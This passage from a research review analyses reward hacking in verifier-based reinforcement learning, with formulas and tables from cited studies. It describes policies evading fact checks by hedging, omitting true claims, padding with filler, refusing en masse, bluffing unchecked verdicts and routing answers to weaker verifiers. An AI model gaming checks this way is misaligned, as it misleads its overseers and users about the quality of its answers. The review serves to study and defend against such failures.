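| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training with checks | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training with checks | 0.77 | No collapse | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
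| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which is good support for the comparison. However, the ranges are wide, most of their endpoints are each based on a single run, and the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters.

Some runs survived at ratios slightly below 1 because the models improved. In the easier logic condition at a ratio of 0.95, the share of checkable answers fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded answers at the model's starting success rate, whether or not they were valid. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the real check survived, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

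A routed reward may teach a policy to get claims right or to evade checks, depending on the type of claim. Practice can make a policy better at finding counterexamples or solving equations. It probably helps less with dates the policy never learned, because being rewarded for one correct date doesn't teach it another. If so, evasion should be a greater risk for factual claims than for code or mathematics. This is an inference from these experiments, which did not train a policy on open-ended factual writing.

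Training also reinforces the unchecked answer on items where it is right. Learning to answer "correct" on correct functions makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones too. For this reason, detection of buggy functions first fell almost to zero in both code models' runs at a ratio of 1.25. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the models on buggy functions alone, it identified 92% of the buggy functions after ten steps, compared with 26% in the mixed run. By step 30, however, it also called every correct function buggy. In a routed system, prompts that need no facts, such as wedding toasts, could similarly teach a policy to write without checkable claims, and it could then do the same on questions that need them.

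Increasing the reward for the checked answer helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The equivalent in factual writing would be filling a toast with unnecessary dates.

### How a small share grows

A policy can learn evasion without knowing about the router or intending to avoid it, but it must already produce some evasive responses for training to reinforce. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, the expected push toward evasion is proportional to the probability of an evasive response times the probability of a non-evasive one, so it is about 25 times as strong when half of responses are evasive as when 1% are. Evasion can therefore increase slowly at first and then accelerate.

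The same product slows recovery once evasion has become dominant. *KARL* (2026) found that with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, every response in a group can end up being an abstention, so they all score the same and learning halts.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse growth in a harder case, where the reward favours neither good nor bad responses. The responses their verifier accepts are either correct (G) or errors it misses, which they call hacks (H). It rejects the rest (N). In a routed reward, a hack would be a response that leaves the verifier nothing to test and still earns as much as a true claim.

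Let s be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For each group, let v be the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. The hacked share grows if and only if

$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + s\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. This could happen if rejected responses tend to be specific and wrong, because learning to write less like them could make the policy vaguer. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It reflects how much the hacks themselves contribute to the update, and for given directions it rises with their share.

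A growing hacked share does not always mean fewer correct responses, because the policy may also be learning to produce fewer rejected ones. If p now stands for the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and dots mark rates of change, correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$p\,\dot{s} > (1 - s)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises.

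Moya and colleagues tested this on contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy makes one choice per prompt. They used eight prompts, each with 16 possible responses of each kind, and the verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start. Leakage started at −1, which opposes hacking, and hack bias started at four times the hacked share, so the hacked share should grow at first only if it starts above 0.25.

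| Starting hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |

The rejected responses also affected the outcome. With a starting share of 0.3, changing only the features of these responses so that leakage started at −3 prevented the later fall, and starting it at +1 made the fall happen earlier. No share of evasive responses is therefore safe in every setting, and the figure of 0.25 is specific to this small problem.

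The researchers also trained a small language model with GRPO on a digit-replacement task in which the verifier read only the last two digits. They had first trained it on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses the verifier would reject. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The prompts contained a hint that made hacking easy, so the run shows how much training can amplify hacking, but not how often this would happen.

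The growth condition assumes a fixed verifier, a reward of 0 or 1, no rejections of correct responses and exact, continuous updates. A fixed verifier is a reasonable assumption for Argos if its components stay frozen and give consistent results. Even a router that reads the response is then part of one fixed scoring rule. The assumption fails for RewardAgent's factuality agent and Xu and colleagues' uncertainty router, because a response's score also depends on the other responses scored with it, which change during training. Most routed rewards also sum several graded scores, so vague and true responses would tie less often than in the bandits.

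The assumption about false rejections is the least realistic for fact checking, where a search may return irrelevant evidence. Moya and colleagues note that their growth condition still holds among accepted responses even if the verifier wrongly rejects some correct ones. But such errors increase the incentive to avoid the check. In the first example, with d = 0 and h = 0.1, a verifier that wrongly rejects one true claim in ten raises the threshold for q from 0.45 to 0.5.

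### What works against avoidance

In the inequality, h is the base reward the policy loses when it avoids a check by giving less detail. Each extra 0.1 of h lowers the threshold for q by 0.05, and with d = 0, avoidance never raises the reward once h reaches 1. Peng and colleagues observed that reward models give higher scores to long, detailed responses, which suggests that h is often positive. Its size relative to a verifier's score is unknown and depends on the weights a designer chooses. The policy may also reduce h by writing long, confident responses that contain nothing to look up.

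The KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, also works against avoidance. For a policy that can adjust each prompt separately, Che and colleagues show that the log-odds of answering settle at their starting value plus the ratio of the expected gain from answering to the penalty's coefficient. Suppose the policy starts by answering 99% of the time and would gain 0.2 by hedging instead. With a coefficient of 0.05, the top of the range they call typical for training from human feedback, it would end up hedging about 36% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would hedge almost always.

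The penalty also weakens as the model nears total refusal, where it would be most useful. If a is the probability of answering, Che and colleagues find that the effects of the reward and the penalty on the choice between answering and refusing are both scaled by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.008 when a is 0.008. In their collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model, both effects had almost vanished. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after about 6,000 steps of near-total refusal. The penalty can slow the start of avoidance but is poorly suited to reversing it.

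Prompts that demand a specific answer probably offer better protection. They make evasive responses rarer at the start, so GRPO has fewer to amplify. Before any reinforcement learning, Che and colleagues' larger model answered 91% of the questions it could answer, but only 51% when the prompt offered the option to abstain. Such prompts also lower the reward for vague responses. A base reward model can recognize that "say when the Sydney Opera House opened" calls for a date, and a mathematics reward that requires a final answer in a fixed format gives no reward to a response without one. A request for a paragraph about the building's history gives much less protection, because a good paragraph could leave out the opening date.

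## Hedging, omission and filler in training for factuality

The closest experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning in which a fact checker runs on every response. These systems have no router, so no policy in them evades one. The policy can still change how much the checker finds to test, and it can do so in at least four ways, shown here as answers to the Opera House prompt:

- Hedging a claim: "The Sydney Opera House may have opened around 1968, though accounts differ."
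- Omitting it: "The Sydney Opera House opened after a long and eventful period of construction."
- Replacing it with an uncheckable one: "The Sydney Opera House opened just when the city was ready for it."
- Padding with easy claims: "The Sydney Opera House, a building in Sydney, Australia, opened in 1968."

Researchers have measured omission and, less directly, padding by counting claims. They did not count hedges or uncheckable statements in those experiments, so it remains a conjecture that policies learn to produce either in open-ended writing.

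### Why precision favours short answers

In VeriScore, a fact checker used in several of these experiments, a language model first extracts the verifiable claims from a response. A search engine then looks for evidence on each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports F of the T extracted claims, the response's precision is F/T.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer consisting of one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer consisting of fifty, but is much easier to write. Ten claims that are each 80% likely to be true have an expected precision of 80%, the same as one such claim, so length alone does not lower the expected score. The policy gains by dropping the claims it is least likely to get right. Each one it drops raises the average for the rest, so it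 can keep gaining until only the claims most likely to be true remain.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also notes that rewards for precision alone favour short, less detailed answers. It studies a different shortcut, where a policy that answers from supplied documents copies sentences from them. Copied sentences are easy to support but may be of little use to the reader.

### A reward with three terms

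To discourage short and irrelevant answers, Chen and colleagues combined three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

The first term is a smoothed version of precision, and the second rewards detail by counting supported claims. In the third, w is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one that the untrained model wrote for the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses a reward of this kind as a baseline, describes the detail and relevance terms as a guard against overly short responses.

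The paper adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also changes what the policy gains from each claim. One true claim now earns 0.5, ten earn 0.91, and a response with no claims earns 0, the same as one whose claims are all false. Under this formula, another claim raises the expected first term whenever its chance of being true exceeds the current F/(T+1). A policy that has made no claims therefore gains from any guess that might be right, while one that has already made many true claims gains only from claims that are fairly likely to be true.

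The vague Opera House sentence earns 0 from the first term if VeriScore finds no claim in it. But VeriScore might extract the claim that construction took a long time, which is true. The sentence would then earn 0.5, the same as the correct date, and only the relevance term could distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds, using 32 GPUs for VeriScore alone. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

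| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Smoothed precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
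| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In the paper's table, training with smoothed precision alone reduced the total number of claims from 45.6 to 40.1. Unsupported claims fell by more than half, while supported claims rose. These results don't support the introduction's statement that a reward for factuality alone taught the model to write much shorter and less detailed responses. A user would want a policy to omit false claims, so this run is poor evidence of evasion. The smoothing may be one reason for this result.

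An earlier stage of the same project gives better evidence of lost detail. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest precision and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision may not be the only cause, because this stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering. When Chen and colleagues built pairs for DPO, they required the two responses to differ in length by no more than about 10%, because the more factual response tends to be shorter and DPO could otherwise teach the model simply to write less.

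The falling win rates in the second and third rows suggest a problem with relevance. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered the average number of supported claims by one.

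The larger detail term produced the most supported claims, but it also produced more unsupported ones and brought the win rate back below 50%. The effect of the smaller detail term is less certain. In a response with 30 supported claims out of 40, adding another claim increases the expected reward only if the claim is likely enough to be true. A weight of 0.01 lowers that threshold from about 0.73 to 0.72, which seems too small a change to explain eight extra supported claims. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

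### All claims or nothing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer loss of detail under a harsher rule. Their main reward term is 1 if the checker supports every claim in the response and 0 if it rejects any. They subtract up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for too little content.

Under this rule, each additional claim makes a response less likely to pass. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, a response with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 4 claims passes 81% of the time. The shorter response gains 0.46 in reward on average and loses at most 0.2 for lacking detail. At 99% per claim, the gain would be only 0.14, so the penalty could be large enough to preserve detail in a very accurate policy but not in a less accurate one.

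For questions without a supplied document, the checker compared each claim with source texts that the policy never saw, and it was instructed to reject any claim those texts did not clearly support. A true fact missing from the sources counted as an error, which strengthens the incentive to leave it out. Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty.

They trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table compares each model before and after training. The tests were questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding), biographies (FActScore) and broader open-ended questions (LongFact). The supported counts are the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

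| Model and benchmark | Claims per response | Supported claims per response | Responses with no false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 35.0 → 79.4 |
| MiMo, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 1.0 → 10.0 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 32.0 → 51.5 |
| Qwen3, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 47.1 → 79.4 |
| Qwen3, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 5.0 → 44.2 |
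| Qwen3, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 38.0 → 73.0 |

On the biographies, the models mostly dropped false claims, and Qwen3 also gave more correct ones. On the other two benchmarks, they dropped many true claims. MiMo lost seven of its twelve supported claims per response on FACTS Grounding. Some of these may have been details that no reader would miss, but Wang and colleagues describe the behaviour as reward hacking, in which the model avoids errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. This is the strongest evidence here that a policy will give a checker less to test when doing so raises its reward.

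Refusals inflate the last column, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. Human evaluators found that the trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of the biography questions, so refusals could account for much of the 44.2%. They don't explain the whole fall in claims, because if 30% of responses contained none, the rest would average only about 11 claims, compared with 16.6 before training.

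### Two ways of asking for more detail

Wang and colleagues tried two replacements for the thin-content penalty. In one, a language model judge compared each response with the original model's answer and gave a reward of 1 if the new response was more informative. The judge was instructed to ignore accuracy. The number of claims barely rose. They suspect that the judge still chose the shorter, more accurate responses because the original model's long answers contained so many errors. If so, the policy could earn the reward for detail without adding any.

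The other replacement divided the number of claims in the response by the number in the original model's answer and capped the result at 1. This restored detail late in training, since the policy could raise the ratio only by writing more claims, but it gave the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks.

The formulas may explain the lower accuracy. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones, and the main term falls to zero at the first false claim and can fall no further. Once a response contains one false claim, adding more brings no further penalty, and each can raise the ratio. Chen and colleagues' detail term avoids this problem because it counts only supported claims.

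### Penalties in a medical model

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes what it calls penalty-induced conservatism. If the reward subtracts the share of claims that a checker rejects, the policy may shorten its answers to avoid the penalty, which also keeps it from practising more complex reasoning. The report also warns that the policy may add many true but trivial statements, which lower the share of errors by increasing the total number of claims, without correcting any errors.

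The system groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once, so repeating a fact in different words earns no extra credit. It then weights each remaining claim by its similarity to the sentences of the response, which is meant to penalize errors in central statements more heavily.

This weighting may not stop padding with new facts. As printed, the formula weights each claim by its greatest similarity to any sentence in the response and does not use the question. An irrelevant fact stated in its own sentence would closely match that sentence and so receive a high weight.

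Second, the system applies the penalty only to responses that already do well on the task. A separate judge gives each response a task score from 0 to 1 based on a list of medical requirements. The penalty is almost zero when this score is below 0.75, half strength at 0.85 and almost full strength above 0.95. This lets the policy learn to give complete answers before the error penalty has much effect, and scoring against the list discourages it from omitting required content.

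But the second part also lets a response influence how much its own fact check counts. Suppose the checker rejects 40% of a response's claims by weight. The total reward is then about 0.75 with a task score of 0.75, 0.65 with a score of 0.85, and 0.55 with a score of 0.95. A policy that couldn't fix its errors would earn more reward by leaving a few requirements unmet. This calculation uses the published formula, but the report doesn't describe a policy behaving this way. The effect also depends on a high error rate. If the checker rejects less than 8% of the claims, a higher task score always raises the total.

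### True but irrelevant claims

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five factuality methods, including Chen and colleagues', on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They define filler as true claims that do not address the prompt, and found it in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answers at length. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, responses with more filler tended to score higher.

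In one example, the prompt asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. The response began with a disclaimer that the model had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The first reward term was 0.93, which requires at least 13 supported claims, and the relevance term was 0. If the response had ended after the disclaimer, the first term would have been 0 and the relevance term at most 0.1. A relevance weight of 0.1 is therefore too small to discourage this kind of answer.

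These findings show that the reward favors filler, but not that training taught the model to produce it. The number of filler claims, calculated as all supported claims minus the relevant ones, was 1.1 per biography for the trained model and 1.4 for the untrained one. On more varied questions, it was 4.4 for the trained model and 4.0 for the untrained one. Training also ran for only 400 steps, about 11% of the published amount, and the average reward hardly changed.

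The share of filler is probably an overestimate too. A language model labelled the claims as relevant or irrelevant, and among the claims on which two human annotators agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the model's "irrelevant" labels. The falling win rates reported by Chen and colleagues are therefore better evidence that training can increase padding, although a win rate measures padding only indirectly.

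VeriScore also gives credit for repetition. In another example, it counted nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader as separate supported claims. Grouping similar claims, as in *Baichuan-M3*, would remove that credit but not the credit for the facts about garden design.

A method called FactAlign favours more claims in a different way, by combining precision with a measure of recall that keeps rising until a response has 100 supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a 2-billion-parameter model with it, the average response shrank from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, an increase that measuring length alone would have missed. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

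### Refusals and one-word answers

A refusal gives the checker nothing to test. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so refusing has the higher expected reward unless the policy is right more than two thirds of the time. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the refusal rate reached 97% to 100% by the final fifth of training.

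A fifth run had the same incentive but refused only 0.2% of the time. It began with a stage of imitation training that made refusals rare, and it used the paper's low learning rate. Starting with rare refusals was not enough to keep them rare, since a run with the same kind of initial stage but ten times the learning rate went from 0.9% refusals in the first fifth of training to 98.4% in the last.

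Scores that exclude refusals can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. On a sample of 500 questions, the released KnowRL model was correct on 5.71% of the questions it attempted, up from 2.00% before training. But its refusal rate had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

However, very short answers don't always come from reinforcement learning. The FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies but averaged 0.4 supported claims per response. Imitation training on short answers had already cut its responses from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning didn't change that length.

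### Hedges and uncheckable claims

Whether a hedge helps the policy depends on how the checker extracts claims. One extractor might ignore "may have opened around 1968" because it asserts nothing definite, while another might remove the hedge and look up the date. Hedging does occur under these rewards, since the Diego Suarez response opens with an expression of doubt. But Amatya and colleagues counted the filler that followed, not the hedges, so their results don't show whether training made hedges more common. Wang and colleagues suggest training a model to match its tone to its confidence, but leave this to future work.

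Wang and colleagues' grader would pass a sentence that makes no checkable claim. It can label sentences such as opinions, greetings and disclaimers as needing no factual support, and a response passes if every sentence either has support or carries this label. For example, "The Sydney Opera House opened just when the city was ready for it" could pass as an opinion, whereas a sentence giving a false opening date would fail. The paper reports the number of claims before and after training but not the share of sentences with this label, so readers can't tell whether the policy replaced checkable claims with sentences like these. *Copying Is Not Grounding* describes a possible defence, comparing individual sentences instead of whole answers so that training never reinforces empty sentences.

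Bottman and Oblomkov came closest to measuring such a switch, in code and logic tasks where they rewarded one verdict without checking it. When the reward for that verdict was high enough, their models learned to bluff, for instance by calling buggy functions correct. Such a verdict is a confident claim, so a policy can avoid a check by making bolder claims as well as vaguer ones.

A policy that bluffs may still represent the right answer internally. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of a model trained on the easier logic task. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had come to give the unchecked answer almost every time. Given one problem where the unchecked answer was right and one where it was wrong, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. By analogy, a policy that stops giving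 opening dates might still represent many of them internally.

Bottman and Oblomkov also prevented some of this bluffing by changing the order of training. They first rewarded only answers that passed the check, then lowered the relative reward for checked answers. On the harder logic task, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while runs with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering. This order gives the policy time to improve its checkable answers before unchecked answers become attractive.

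### What each formula rewards

Most of these results fit a simple reading of the reward formulas. The table considers each term separately, and its last column shows what behavior the term should encourage based on the formula, whether or not an experiment has confirmed it.

| Reward term | With no checkable claim | Another claim helps if | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, F/T | Undefined, so the designer must choose | It is likelier to be true than the average claim | Fewer doubtful claims |
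| Every claim must pass | Full score | Never | Fewer claims |
| Penalty for the share rejected | No penalty | It is likelier to pass than the average claim | Fewer doubtful claims, or more easy ones |
| Smoothed precision, F/(T+1) | 0, as for false claims | Its chance of being true exceeds the current score | More easy claims, and guesses when there is nothing else to say |
| Detail, log(1+F) | 0 | It might be true | More claims |
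| Ratio to the original model's claims | 0 | The response has fewer claims than the original | More claims, true or false |
| KnowRL's reward for refusing | 1, for a refusal | Not applicable: an answer beats refusing above two-thirds accuracy | More refusals on hard questions |
| Fixed reward for an unchecked verdict | The fixed reward | Not applicable: a checkable attempt must earn more on average | Bolder claims, if the unchecked verdict is a confident one |

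Wang and colleagues' models lost the most detail under a rule that gives the full score to responses that make no claims. Chen and colleagues' reward gives such responses no credit, and their policy wrote more supported claims. This fits the earlier point about the unchecked score, but the projects also used different models, questions and checkers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

In all the experiments on factual writing, the checker had a chance to catch a false date. If a router skipped the check, a response with a false date could earn the same unchecked score as one with no date. Training would then encourage vagueness less and false claims that the router overlooks more. A drop in the number of claims would also no longer be a reliable sign of evasion.

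## Measuring what escapes the checks

Reward can rise because a policy gets more dates right or because it keeps its dates away from the fact checker, and the reward curve alone doesn't show which happened. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in code. A model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification, and the reward rose quickly over an estimated 200,000 calls to that tool. But the increase could have come from valid syntax, real proofs, or changes to the problem that the anti-cheating checks missed. The paper therefore treats the curve as evidence that the model was optimizing the reward, but not necessarily that its programs were getting better.

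### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues, who derived the growth condition for hacking, also proved that more logging does not solve this problem. They again assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. The training record they consider contains every prompt, response and verifier label, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It lacks only an independent judgement of which responses are correct.

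The proof compares a world where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same labels in both. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices, the first prompt, response, reward and update are identical in the two worlds, and so is every later step. Any alarm computed from the record of the run therefore goes off equally often in both worlds.

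Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not show which ones. For any accepted response, the record could be the same whether the response is correct or wrong, so a method that labels responses from the record alone must have at least a 50% chance of mislabeling it in one of those two cases. The record alone also cannot guarantee that an update will reduce errors. An update that makes errors rarer in one case would make correct responses rarer in the case where the correct and wrong responses are swapped. The same limit applies to penalties for drifting from the starting model, because they use no information about correctness.

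If a router skips the fact check on two Opera House responses, one with the year 1968 and one with 1973, and the year doesn't affect the base reward model's score, both get the same total and the log is the same whichever year is right. The proofs concern a verifier that only accepts or rejects, but the comparison of two worlds needs only a scoring rule that stays the same whichever responses are correct. It should therefore also cover the responses a router leaves unchecked.

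These results rule out a guarantee that holds in every possible world. As Moya and colleagues point out, a monitor may still work on some tasks, because knowledge of the task can exclude some of those worlds. For example, anyone who knows that the building opened in 1973 can exclude the worlds in which 1968 is right. The trainer needs some knowledge of this kind from outside the reward.

### Scoring the same responses twice

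*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a policy's output with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers the policy never trained against. A policy that has really improved should score well with both. The survey also warns that a verifier's accuracy on ordinary output overstates its value in training, because ordinary output has not been optimized to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

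In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the two scores diverged while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. The checks behind their reward depend on the response. Hand-written rules first compare the final answer with the known solution, and a small language model checks it again only if the rules reject it. The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 14% of correct ones, usually because of an unexpected format.

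For an independent measure, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge whether the policy's answers matched the solutions. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. The researchers had also fine-tuned the small verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

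The fine-tuned verifier did worse in training than the original verifier. After about 450 iterations, the reward it gave surged without a matching rise in GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for training with the original verifier and 55.0% for training on the rules alone.

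An opening brace can earn a reward here only because the rules reject it, which sends it to a second verifier, a model that accepts it. The policy had learned to produce answers that went to the weaker verifier. This differs from routing evasion because a check still ran, but it shows that a policy can exploit routing that depends on its response. Calls to the second verifier probably rose as the hacking got worse, although the paper does not report them.

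A training run in which the policy doesn't exploit the verifier is only limited evidence that the verifier is sound. Before fine-tuning, the small verifier accepted 23.6% of wrong answers consisting of empty symbols, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to do so.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

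An average score can hide wrong credit if the policy is also improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked only at what the policy had just learned to earn. Their reward uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a language model decides which criteria a response meets. Every 25 training steps they computed an exploitation rate:

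$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria on 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all reject that credit. The rate is the share of newly earned credit that all three judges reject. It is a conservative measure, because a credit is left out of the numerator if even one judge accepts it.

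With the weaker training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the medical policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint.

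The exploitation rate can rise while the number of wrong credits stays flat, because as a policy runs out of criteria it can honestly learn to meet, the remaining changes may be mostly borderline cases. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, given the lack of any such rise with the stronger verifier and the fall on HealthBench.

Calling three large models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and calculated how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's.

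This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which shows only that the measure isn't guaranteed to work. The measure worked on these tasks, but the researchers could establish that only by comparing it with the panel. Anyone using it on a routed reward would need to repeat that comparison.

### When nobody checks for the failure

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger verifier is closer to the routing problem. The three judges preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

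The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the study did not include retraining with a different balance of criteria.

A better verifier cannot catch failures that the rubric doesn't tell it to test for. A router that skips the fact checker creates the same kind of gap. Even a perfect fact checker, if it ran only where the router called it, would miss every false date in the outputs the router didn't send to it. An outside measure must therefore not depend on the router's choice of what to check.

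### Which errors the reward curve hides

GPT-4o and the panel also make mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. Each problem is a set of access rules that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for the program to work out which ones could settle each decision.

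The policy must explain a decision by citing the features that mattered. Its exact score increases with the share of cited features that were relevant and the share of necessary features that it cited, and decreases for excess length or the wrong decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the exact score or a version with one deliberate fault as the reward. They also ran the exact scoring program on every response, whichever reward they used in training.

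The starting model scored 0.731 on rule sets held out from training. The table shows the results at the end of training, with two values where the researchers trained twice. The loss is the difference from the average true score of the two runs with the exact verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Its own reward at the end | True score | Loss | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
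| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 | | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Tests only whether the cited features could settle the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.20, 0.23 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 1.00 | 0.692 | 0.18 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Tests only the decision | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.16 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.81 | 0.821 | 0.05 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
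| Misreads 15% at random | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.19, 0.22 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.46 | 0.641 | 0.23 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.03, 0.07 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.00, 0.03 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 1.00 | 0.865 | 0.01 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

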